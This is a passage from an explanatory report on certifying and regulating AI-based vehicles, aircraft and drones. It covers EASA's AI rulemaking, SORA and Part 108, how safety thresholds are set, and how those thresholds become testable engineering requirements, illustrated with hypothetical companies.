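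The requirement to cover the whole ODD is especially hard to meet. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small cells to check the data in each. If Fulmar divides distance, height, sideways offset and visibility into ten bands each, it has 10,000 cells, which is manageable. If it adds sun angle, rain, runway surface and dirt on the lens, also in ten bands each, it has 100 million cells, and test flights will never reach many of them.

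More images cannot close this gap completely. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour across a large input space, and turns to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined range. A solver called Reluplex proved ten such properties for early neural networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Those networks took in a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Fulmar's network takes in an image, and nobody has a formula for which images contain a runway. Formal methods can help show that its answers are stable, but whether those answers are correct still depends heavily on the data.

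### The 2025 proposal and its limits

On 10 November 2025 EASA began to turn this guidance into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The NPA sorts uses of AI into levels by how authority is divided between the system and the human. The table applies these levels to Fulmar's camera.

| Level | Role of the AI | What the camera might do |
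|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to the human's information | Outlines the runway on a display |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Advises the pilot to abandon the landing |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the human's direction | Steers the approach while the pilot supervises |
| 2B | Shares tasks with the human, under supervision | Takes over parts of the approach as the pilot's workload changes |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a human can override it | Lands the aircraft with a remote supervisor |
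| 3B | Decides and acts, and no human can override it | Lands the aircraft alone |

The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* reports that the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that learn while operating, and systems that mix machine learning with symbolic reasoning where the safety impact is high. It also excludes AI tools that verify other work without an independent human check.

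Whether the camera could qualify depends on how the crew uses it. It could qualify for use on a clear day, when a pilot who sees the real runway can ignore a wrong outline. It could not if the pilot relied on it alone in thick fog, because the pilot could fly into the ground. Fulmar might bring the fog case within the limits by adding an independent radio landing aid and disconnecting the camera whenever the two disagreed, but it would have to show that this check works.

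Within those limits, the proposal assigns an assurance level from AL2 to AL6 based on a hazard's severity, from H1 (fatalities) to H5 (no impact), and its likelihood. It measures likelihood against numerical targets of the kind aviation has long used. 120magl gives automated taxiing as a possible H3 case that would need AL3. The scale presumably starts at AL2 because AL1 would be for the catastrophic cases that EASA has left out.

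The system can still be updated under the ban on learning in service. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that learning must take place offline and that a new model must go through a controlled and documented change. Fulmar may collect images from Skua's flights and retrain on them, but the twelve aircraft must keep using the approved network until the new one has passed. This ensures that the evidence applies to a known version, and it is similar to the UN paper's position on cars.

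Companies would also have to keep assessing the system after approval. According to EASA's account in Halldale, they must define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can trace. Fulmar might count how often pilots reject the camera's outline. If that rate doubled at one airport, Fulmar would have to find the cause, which might be something ordinary such as new runway lights.

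#### Where the rules stand

NPA 2025-07 is still a proposal. Comments closed in February 2026, and EASA needs a second proposal to connect the NPA's general requirements to the rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the scope of the rulemaking, lists 17 regulations and frameworks that may need amending, including those on aircraft design, continuing airworthiness, airline operations and drones. EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but its September 2026 list of recent AI work did not include it. EASA publishes its rulemaking dates in the European safety plan, and a revised plan is due around the end of the year.

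The guidance has meanwhile moved ahead of the rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Comments closed on 12 August. The proposal does not permit Fulmar to sell a Level 3 aircraft. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050. The earliest approvals are likely to be modest. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway-overrun alerts, followed by systems that detect other traffic.

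Pilots and companies disagree about how far even the present proposal should go. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use. A strict reading of this position would rule out Fulmar's network even in an advisory role. The regulatory team at CAE, a training and simulator company, describes the proposal more favourably, as a technology-independent framework to support the use of AI across aviation.

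The pilots are right that a label such as "human oversight" proves little, and EASA has warned that placing a human in the loop is not enough. The pilots' demand for full transparency is harder to defend, because a pilot can use the camera safely without understanding every calculation. The pilot does need to know when the camera is unreliable and have time to act, and Fulmar can test for both.

The FAA has moved more slowly towards binding rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets principles, which include treating systems that continue to learn in use separately from those that have finished learning, starting with low-risk applications, and holding people, not the AI, accountable. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reported that the FAA was in the group that helped to develop EASA's proposal, alongside Boeing, Thales and Amazon.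 The FAA's involvement should make later recognition easier, though it does not commit the agency to the same requirements.

Both authorities are also waiting for a common engineering standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing together. It defines a development process for the machine-learning parts of a system. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) described it in October as still a draft. Once it is published, each authority must still recognise it before it becomes an accepted way to comply. Until then, Fulmar has to agree its method project by project.

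### Drones in Europe

Suppose Tern also delivered parcels by drone. EU rules divide drone flights into three categories. "Open" flights are low-risk and need no prior authorisation. "Certified" flights, such as those that carry people, need approvals much like Fulmar's. Tern's deliveries would fall into the "specific" category between them, where a company usually assesses the risk of the planned operation and asks the national authority for permission.

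The standard method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. The group published version 2.5 in 2024, and EASA adopted it in 2025. Tern first describes the flight, then works out two kinds of risk.

Ground risk depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below. Tern's drone is 2.5 metres across, flies at up to 30 metres per second and crosses a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre. That gives a ground class of 6. A parachute that meets SORA's middle standard lowers it to 5.

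Air risk depends on how often the drone might meet crewed aircraft, from "a" (hardly ever) to "d" (often). Low flight over a built-up area outside controlled airspace normally starts at "c". The two classes together give an assurance level from I to VI:

| Final ground class | Air risk a | Air risk b | Air risk c | Air risk d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
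| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Tern is at level IV. If it also avoids busy streets and reaches ground class 4, it stays at level IV because the air risk now determines the level. It drops to level III only if it can also show that few aircraft use that airspace, which lowers the air risk to "b". A company that spends its whole budget on parachutes to reduce ground risk may therefore not lower its level.

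The level determines how strictly Tern must meet a list of objectives on design, maintenance, crew training and procedures, and how much proof it must provide. At level IV, EASA normally has to verify the drone's design, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate. According to Agence Europe's *EASA consults on guidance for drone airworthiness* (2025), EASA published detailed airworthiness guidance for consultation in July 2025 for drones that do not have to be certified. The guidance covers subjects such as structures and the flight manual.

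SORA does not explain how to assure a neural network, so Tern will still need the separate AI guidance if its drones use one to avoid other aircraft. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists this use among EASA's examples.

### Part 108 in the United States

American drone companies have mostly worked under Part 107, which dates from 2016 and requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight. To fly farther, an operator needs an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. Waivers suit a single power line inspection better than a delivery network with hundreds of flights a day.

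The FAA proposed Part 108 in August 2025 to make drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight routine. The rule would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, at heights up to 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). The drones could not carry people and would have to take off from designated sites with controlled access. Smaller operations would need a permit, while larger or riskier ones would need a certificate and a safety management system (SMS). A companion rule, Part 146, would certify companies that supply automated data services, such as services that keep drones apart in flight.

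Under Part 108, the manufacturer would declare that the drone meets standards the FAA has accepted, without obtaining a type certificate. This is closer to how Corrie certifies its car in the United States than to how Fulmar certifies its aircraft. SORA starts from the particular flight, whereas Part 108 would set limits in advance for whole classes of operation. That should be quicker for Tern if its service fits a class, but would leave Tern less room to argue that an unusual flight is safe.

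The most fiercely disputed part of the proposal would require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically to yield to a Part 108 drone in some circumstances. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists the exceptions, which cover aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, busy controlled airspace, and the most densely populated areas. AOPA, which represents private pilots and aircraft owners, wants to keep the present rules, which depend on how well each aircraft can manoeuvre, and wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft whether or not it broadcasts. Its objection is strong because a pilot cannot easily yield to a small drone that is nearly invisible from the cockpit, so in practice the drone may have to avoid the aircraft anyway. However, drones need extra sensors to detect aircraft that do not broadcast, and these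 add weight and cost.

The FAA reopened comments on this question in January 2026 and missed the 1 February deadline that a presidential order had set for the final rule. DroneXL (2026) blamed the dispute for the delay. On 10 July the FAA sent the final text to the White House office that reviews regulations, but its content is not public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still going on when Congress's deadline passed on 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The published rule may therefore differ from the proposal, including on right of way. For now, Tern would need waivers or exemptions to fly parcels beyond visual line of sight in the United States, and normally an air carrier certificate to charge for delivering them.

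## Setting the overall safety threshold

Before Corrie can show that its car is safe enough, someone has to decide what counts as safe enough. The standard could be a limit on deaths per hour or a requirement to drive as a careful person would. These need different evidence, and a car can meet one but not the other.

### Five ways to state a threshold

An absolute accident rate is the simplest threshold. The authority picks a maximum, such as one death per ten million hours of driving, and applies it to every system. The limit does not loosen if human drivers get worse, and anyone with the crash record can check whether a system meets it. It works best where trips are similar, as airline flights are. On the road, a single figure has to cover both motorways and school streets, where the risks per mile are very different.

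Comparison with the average driver allows for this, provided the human data come from similar streets. A car that beats the average should reduce crashes on the miles it takes over. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose they account for 10% of miles and crash five times as often per mile as everyone else. A car that matched the average would then crash 40% more often than a sober, attentive driver (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4).

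The competent and careful driver standard excludes those people from the comparison. In this example, Corrie's car would have to crash about 29% less often than the average to meet it. The standard also applies to single manoeuvres. A car that drives past stopped school buses might pass a comparison of crash rates if its overall record is excellent, but it would fail this standard because no careful driver would do that. But nobody knows careful drivers' crash rate precisely, because crash statistics do not separate them out.

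Under a net-improvement test, the authority asks whether the roads are safer with the service than they would be without it. This can reveal harm that doesn't show up in crash rates per mile. Because Tern's cars run empty for nearly half their miles, they could crash 40% less often per mile than private cars but about 20% more often per passenger mile (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). The result would be worse still if most of Tern's passengers used to take the bus. However, nobody can observe the same city without the service, so the answer always depends on an estimate.

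"Absence of unreasonable risk" is the broadest of the five. It lets an authority weigh rare dangers, foreseeable misuse and the quality of the engineering along with the crash rate. It also leaves much to the authority's judgement, and some who replied to Britain's 2025 call for evidence thought it too vague to apply (*Automated vehicles*). The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

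Most regimes combine these thresholds. UN Regulation No. 185 combines the absence of unreasonable risk with the standard of a competent and careful driver. Britain's 2024 Act combines the same driver standard with a net improvement in road safety.

### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation's best-known safety number is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Britain's civil aviation authority laid the basis for it in the 1960s, when it was certifying Concorde. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out the reasoning:

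1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. About a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. A new aircraft's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours.
3. An aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. Sharing the allowance equally gives each condition one in a billion hours.

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, regardless of which faults cause it. Concorde's standard limited only the total risk from all failure conditions. Adding up the risk from every hazard proved onerous, so the British authority later assumed there were about 100 failure conditions and set a limit for each one. The FAA adopted this approach in 1982.

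The limit is one end of a scale on which worse outcomes must be rarer:

| Severity | Effect | Highest accepted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or a little more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
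| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The limit applies to each condition separately, so it is much less strict than it can seem. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulates 75 million flight hours. Over that time, a single condition at the limit has about a 7% chance of occurring. If 100 conditions were all exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer seven or eight catastrophes. An aircraft with several hundred such conditions could meet every individual limit and still exceed the original total.

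The FAA has kept these values because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It does not treat them as goals for the accident rate. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is, and it does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience shows that the condition can occur.

The values are also meant only for "statistically controllable" hazards. Fulmar can estimate how often its camera's power supply will fail because engineers have records of similar parts, but it has no such records of how often a neural network will mistake a wet road for a runway. Even so, EASA plans to extend the limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

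#### Targets for drones

SORA, the risk assessment for drone flights, sets targets for the risk to people who gain nothing from the flight. It allows one death on the ground per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions with crewed aircraft, it allows about one per ten million flight hours where most of the traffic is light aircraft, and one per billion where airliners fly.

The classes that Tern worked through for its parcel drone follow from the ground target. Ground class 5 corresponds to roughly one death in every 100 crashes, and assurance level IV to about one loss of control in 10,000 flight hours. Multiplying these rates gives the target of one death per million flight hours. If Tern's drones flew 100,000 hours a year and only just met the target, they would kill someone on the ground about once in ten years.

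These numbers are a poor guide to how strict the thresholds are, because they count different things. One airliner crash in ten million hours, with 200 people aboard, could mean 20 deaths per million hours. That is 20 times SORA's limit for people on the ground, though most of the people at risk are passengers who chose to fly.

### Europe's figure for automated vehicles

In a footnote to its 2022 regulation, the European Commission suggests an indicative limit for road vehicles of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. It based this limit on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The Commission did not change the footnote when it amended the regulation in March 2026.

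Road statistics usually count deaths per mile or kilometre, so a rate of one death per ten million hours needs converting. At 50 km/h, ten million hours is 500 million kilometres, or about 311 million miles, so the rate is about 0.32 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Measure | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 10 million hours at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| EU indicative limit | 0.32 | 1.0 |
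| Great Britain, all traffic | about 0.5 | about 1.5 |
| Germany, all traffic | about 0.6 | about 1.9 |
| United States, all traffic | about 1.2 | about 3.7 |

The British figure is 1,624 deaths in 2023 divided by about 330 billion vehicle miles. The death total is quoted in *Automated vehicles*, by the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), a British safety charity. The American and German figures are for 2024. NHTSA's early estimates of the American rate for 2025 were slightly lower, at around 1.1. The EU usually publishes its rate by population, about 45 deaths per million people in 2024, because its members do not all measure traffic in the same way.

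At 50 km/h, the EU's hourly limit is equivalent to about a quarter of the American death rate per mile and two-thirds of the British one. But robotaxis in a busy city are slower. If Tern's cars average 15 mph, the same limit allows 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles, which is higher than the British average for all roads. An hourly limit allows more deaths per mile in slow traffic, where pedestrians are most exposed, so an authority that uses one should also check the rate per mile.

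National rates and fleet records also count deaths differently. A national rate counts each death once, while a fleet's record normally includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, even if another driver caused it. Counting human drivers' crashes the same way would raise their rate, so the comparison in the table is somewhat unfair to automated cars.

Corrie does not have to use the EU's figure. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking account of available accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the technology. It may choose another metric if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk. Serious injuries would be a reasonable choice because they are more common than deaths, so results would come sooner. A company might pick whichever metric makes its car look best, so the authority should ask for the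 choice and the reasons for it before the results come in.

For valet parking, the amendment sets a much stricter rule that doesn't use a rate. The car must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path. A car could plausibly meet this requirement at parking speeds, but few engineers would promise that it could at 50 km/h.

### Britain's case against a number

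British courts already judge drivers by the competent and careful standard, which the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* describes as the legal benchmark for human driving. For automated vehicles, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered two alternatives: a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but opinions divided beyond that. When ministers proposed the competent and careful standard in 2022, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. The UK government's *Self-driving vehicle safety ambition consultation* records that ministers kept the standard.

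In June 2026 the department proposed judging whether a car meets this standard mainly by its behaviour (*Automated vehicles*). The draft principles cover vehicle control, hazard perception, traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adapting to conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. Its model is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, well above the level of an ordinary licence holder.

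Some people had asked for a number instead. They suggested that automated vehicles should have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or match the safest few per cent of them. The department gave three reasons for leaving this out:

- **Too little data.** Early deployments will be too small, and cover too few places, to show with statistical confidence whether a vehicle meets a number.
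- **Weak benchmarks.** Risk varies between types of road, local data are thin, official statistics may miss some collisions, and some police forces have had trouble recording them.
- **Late results.** Collision rates are lagging indicators, so the minister cannot know them when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

These are good reasons not to make meeting a number a condition of entry, but weaker reasons to have no number at all. The same government has set a target of cutting deaths and serious injuries on British roads by 65% by 2035, using statistics with the same flaws. It must also report each year on whether automated vehicles are as safe as careful and competent drivers and whether they have improved road safety. If it sets no figure beforehand, ministers will have to decide what counts as success after seeing the results.

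The department's case also assumes, without testing it, that if each vehicle shows careful and competent behaviour, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. Examiners can infer a lot from a short human driving test because people who handle ordinary junctions well usually cope with unusual ones. A machine may not generalise in the same way. Respondents to the 2025 call for evidence pointed out that automated vehicles vary less than people do and might therefore be consistently wrong in certain situations (*Automated vehicles*). If Corrie's software misjudges pedestrians who turn back, all 200 of Tern's cars will misjudge them.

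#### The case for a higher bar

Several respondents thought the competent and careful standard was too low. They argued that it accepts the current death toll, ignores the advantages of machines that never tire, and might not persuade the public. Their alternatives included a quantitative test, such as being ten times safer than human drivers. In Britain, that would mean about 0.05 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, Tern's fleet, at 10 million miles a year, would cause one death in 200 years.

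RoSPA wants careful human driving to be "a floor, not a ceiling", with measurable improvements over the safest and most competent drivers. It wants authorities to examine how the system makes decisions and handles uncertainty instead of relying on crash statistics alone. A typical British driver covers about 285,000 miles in a lifetime, according to figures RoSPA cites. At Britain's road death rate, that is one death for roughly every 700 lifetimes of driving. The combined record of drivers, cars and roads is harder to beat than drivers' many mistakes suggest.

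The department replied that nobody has defined a standard above "careful and competent". Most of the behaviours that respondents listed for the higher standard also appeared in their descriptions of the lower one (*Automated vehicles*). The department also warned that extra requirements would depart from the UN rules and slow authorisation. Its first point is fair if the standard consists of behaviours, since it is hard to say what stopping more carefully at a red light would involve. The point is much less persuasive if the standard consists of outcomes, because "half as many serious injuries per mile" is easy to define, even if it takes time to measure.

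Some respondents suggested a sensible compromise in which the government would judge design, testing and engineering practice before launch, then compare the vehicles with human drivers as data accumulate. For this to work, the government would need to publish in advance the safety threshold and the mileage at which it will apply the test.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the transport technology association ITS UK, supported the draft as a strong and sensible foundation. The government had announced no decision by early December. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), it plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation.

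### Whether a lower total can hide a higher risk

A threshold for total harm does not control who suffers it. Suppose human drivers in Tern's city cause 100 serious injuries over a certain number of miles, and automated cars produce the results below over the same distance.

| People injured | Human drivers | Automated cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 60 | 20 | −67% |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 30 | +20% |
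| Cyclists | 15 | 18 | +20% |
| Total | 100 | 68 | −32% |

These cars would easily pass a test based on the total, even though they would make the streets more dangerous for people who get no benefit from riding in them.

Whether they would pass in Britain depends on which of the department's statements applies. Its explanation of the policy rules out improving overall safety at the expense of any group. Under the draft principle, which is looser, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group (*Automated vehicles*). A manufacturer could argue that a 20% rise in cyclist injuries is proportionate when total injuries fall by a third. If the government means that no group should be worse off, it should put that in the principle.

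EU law limits the trade-off in the design of the system. The system may not put the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside it, and its strategy for avoiding collisions must take account of how vulnerable other road users are (European Commission). These rules should stop Corrie from programming the car to favour its passengers, but they would not prevent accidental unfairness, where the car detects cyclists less reliably than it detects vans.

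The British department cites encouraging figures from Waymo, which reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer with both cyclists and motorcyclists. But those results come from one operator in American cities, and the categories are broad. Respondents to the call for evidence worried about wheelchair users, people with guide dogs, and children, whom sensors may miss because they are short. A good average for pedestrians could hide a poor result for any of these groups.

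Of the 59 respondents who answered the question, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness (*Automated vehicles*). Opponents said that the UN rules already cover fairness, or that it has nothing to do with road safety. The second objection fails because, as the table shows, an authority that looks only at the total would miss the extra injuries to cyclists.

The most direct remedy is a separate limit for each group, set no higher than the rate for human drivers on similar streets. RoSPA warns that people may walk or cycle less because they fear automated vehicles. Pedestrian injuries could then fall even if crossing the street had become more dangerous. The authority therefore needs to know how much people walk and cycle, as well as how often they get hurt. Small groups will have few injuries, so their limits will take longer to check.

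### Whether a stricter threshold costs lives

If automated cars are already safer than human drivers, each month of delay leaves people doing driving that the cars would do more safely. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Under nearly all the assumptions they tried, the 10% threshold saved more lives, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives in the United States over several decades.

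A hypothetical country with 1,600 road deaths a year, about as many as Great Britain, shows where such gains come from. Automated cars drive 1% of its miles in their first year and one percentage point more each year after that. A strict threshold would delay their introduction by five years.

In those five years, the cars replace human driving that would have caused 240 deaths. Because they are 10% safer, they prevent 24 of those deaths. If all automated cars are 75% safer from the sixth year under either policy, the early start saves another 60 lives a year, because automated cars then drive 6% of miles instead of 1%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having more automated cars in use once they are much safer, and fairly little from the early cars.

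A notorious crash could also erase the head start. If it led the country to halt all automated driving in the sixth and seventh years, the halt would lead to about 156 extra deaths, far more than the early cars had prevented. This risk is RoSPA's main argument for accepting delay. It thinks a higher safety threshold makes such incidents less likely, and that a pause could badly damage public confidence. The history of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, gives this argument some support. Cruise stopped its driverless service in 2023 after a car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and it never carried the public without a driver again. But Waymo kept running in the same city and grew, so one company's failure need not stop the others.

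A more basic objection is that the authority doesn't know in advance that a car is 10% safer; it has only test results and an estimate. If the cars turn out to be 10% more dangerous, the same policy causes 24 additional deaths in the first five years instead of saving lives. The smaller the improvement a threshold requires, the more easily an error in the estimate can turn the expected gain into a loss.

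The effect of a high threshold has also changed since 2017, when it meant waiting for better technology. Research by Waymo found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025 (*Automated vehicles*). On that measure, Waymo would have met a requirement to be 75% safer. The requirement might have kept out newer companies, protecting the public from weaker systems but also reducing competition and slowing the spread of the service.

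An authority can avoid much of this conflict by tying the threshold to the size of the fleet. Tern's cars drive 10 million miles a year, a distance over which human drivers would cause about 0.05 deaths at the British rate. If the cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers, the fleet would cause one extra death in about 20 years. If equally dangerous automated cars drove 1% of British traffic, they would cause about 16 extra deaths a year. An authority can therefore reasonably admit a small fleet on good evidence of careful driving, and demand proof of a lower injury rate for each group of road users before letting the fleet grow.

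## Turning the threshold into requirements that can be tested

To get limits that engineers can test, Corrie divides the overall limit of one death in ten million hours among the hazards on its list, then turns each hazard's share into limits on components and on how the car drives. Engineers can measure how quickly a brake controller responds and how often it fails, but they can't test it against the overall limit.

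### Sharing out the risk

Suppose Corrie adopts the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Its engineers list the events that could kill someone, estimate how often each event would be fatal, and give each one a share of the limit. The list here has four entries and a reserve, though a real one would have several hundred entries.

| Hazard | Share of the limit | Chance that one event kills | Highest acceptable rate |
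|---|---|---|---|
| Car loses its view of the road ahead | 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 per million hours |
| Brakes do not respond | 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 per 10 million hours |
| Car stops in a moving traffic lane | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 100,000 hours |
| Car hits a pedestrian whose path it misjudged | 40% | 1 in 20 | 1 per 1.25 million hours |
| Hazards nobody has listed | 30% | Unknown | None |

The third column grades severity, which is why the car is allowed to stop in a traffic lane 100 times as often as its brakes are allowed to fail. Corrie chose the shares. It gives the largest to misjudged pedestrians because it expects that hazard to be the hardest to reduce, and an auditor can reasonably ask for evidence of this. The reserve is the easiest entry to take from when a hazard exceeds its share.

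#### Two sensors and a shared connector

Engineers use a fault tree to trace each hazard to components. They put the hazard at the top, write its possible causes underneath, and continue down until they reach parts whose failure rates they know. They add the probabilities when any one of several rare faults would cause the event above, and multiply them when it would take several independent faults together.

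Corrie's car detects what is on the road ahead with a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It can drive safely with either one. Each fails about once in 10,000 hours. Tern's technicians check both before every ten-hour shift, so each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a shift, and the chance that both fail is one in a million. That is one double failure in ten million hours, a tenth of the rate the table allows. Tern's fleet drives about 670,000 hours a year at 15 mph, so one of its cars would lose both sensors about once every 15 years.

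The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and these are not, because both sensors draw power through the same connector. If 5% of sensor failures come from that connector and disable both sensors at once, the car loses its view once in 200,000 hours. That rate is five times the limit, and Tern would see such a failure three or four times a year. A third sensor on the same connector would hardly help. Corrie has to separate the power supplies or otherwise reduce shared failures to below 1% of sensor failures.

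The result also depends on how often Tern's technicians check the sensors. If they checked after every 70 hours of driving instead of every ten, the independent failures alone would become seven times as frequent, because there would be more time for a second fault to occur before the first was found. The checking interval is therefore a safety requirement, and Corrie has to tell Tern so.

#### Assurance levels

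Fault trees work badly for software, which does not wear out. A program with a design mistake fails whenever the right conditions arise, and two copies of it fail together. Aviation authorities therefore don't ask for a failure rate. They set how rigorously the developer must work, according to the worst outcome a mistake could cause. For software, the standard DO-178C turns each level into a number of objectives:

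| Worst outcome | Development assurance level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 |
| Major | C | 62 |
| Minor | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | E | None |

Levels A and B look almost the same in this table, but someone independent of the developer must check 30 of the objectives at Level A and only 18 at Level B. The required level can also depend on the design. If two independent systems would both have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, aviation's development guidelines let the manufacturer build both to Level B instead of one to Level A. The manufacturer must then show that the systems are independent, which they are not if the teams building them worked from the same mistaken specification.

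An assurance level describes the care taken in development, not a measured failure rate, so an engineer who writes 10⁻⁹ beside "Level A" in a fault tree has made the number up.

Carmakers use a similar scale from ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, but its letters run the other way, with D the strictest. The grade depends on severity, exposure, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. An ordinary car often gets credit on that last factor for having an alert driver, but Corrie cannot.

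### A limit for one manoeuvre

Vehicle faults accounted for less than 1% of accidents in Great Britain in 2022, according to *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024). An automated car can crash with every part working, for example because it fails to detect a cyclist in the rain or wrongly predicts what a pedestrian will do. The European Commission calls protection against malfunctions "functional safety" and protection against these other hazards "operational safety". Requirements for operational safety must therefore specify how the car should behave.

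Some requirements are easier to test than others. Op den Camp and de Gelder sort those in the UN regulation on automated lane keeping into three types. Specific requirements, such as a minimum following distance, have a measure and a limit, so each test gives a pass or a fail. General ones, such as avoiding every reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, need an argument about which collisions those are. "Soft" ones, such as steady driving that does not confuse others, have no set measure, so the manufacturer has to show the authority how the car behaves.

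The EU's rule for a vehicle that cuts in front of an automated car is specific. It uses time to collision, the time until the two would touch if neither changed speed. The automated car must avoid a crash if, when the other vehicle is 30 cm into its lane, the time to collision is at least:

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the car's maximum deceleration, ρ is the time the car takes to start braking, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. The formula is a stopping distance divided by v to give a time. The gap shrinks by vρ before the car starts to brake, by roughly another vτ/2 because the brakes build up gradually, and by v²/(2β) under full braking.

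At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, with β = 6 m/s², ρ = 0.1 s and τ = 0.3 s, the result is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. This matches the regulation's table and corresponds to a gap of about 27 metres.

| Closing speed | Ordinary vehicle | Gap for an ordinary vehicle | Vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 4 m | 1.32 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 13 m | 2.47 s |
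| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 27 m | 3.63 s |

The last column is more lenient. A shuttle with standing passengers has to avoid only the cut-ins that leave it at least 3.63 seconds, because the rule assumes it brakes gently enough that they don't fall. If a cyclist cuts in, the rule assumes that even the shuttle brakes hard.

#### What the cut-in rule leaves out

The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. It also doesn't cover how the car behaved before the cut-in. A good driver who sees a van edging towards the lane line slows down early, but a car that waits and then brakes at full force also satisfies the rule, even though the driver behind may not be able to stop.

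The formula also assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed. If a van cuts in five metres ahead at the same speed, the gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite until the van brakes. The separate requirement to cope with a braking vehicle in front does not apply when another vehicle has just cut in.

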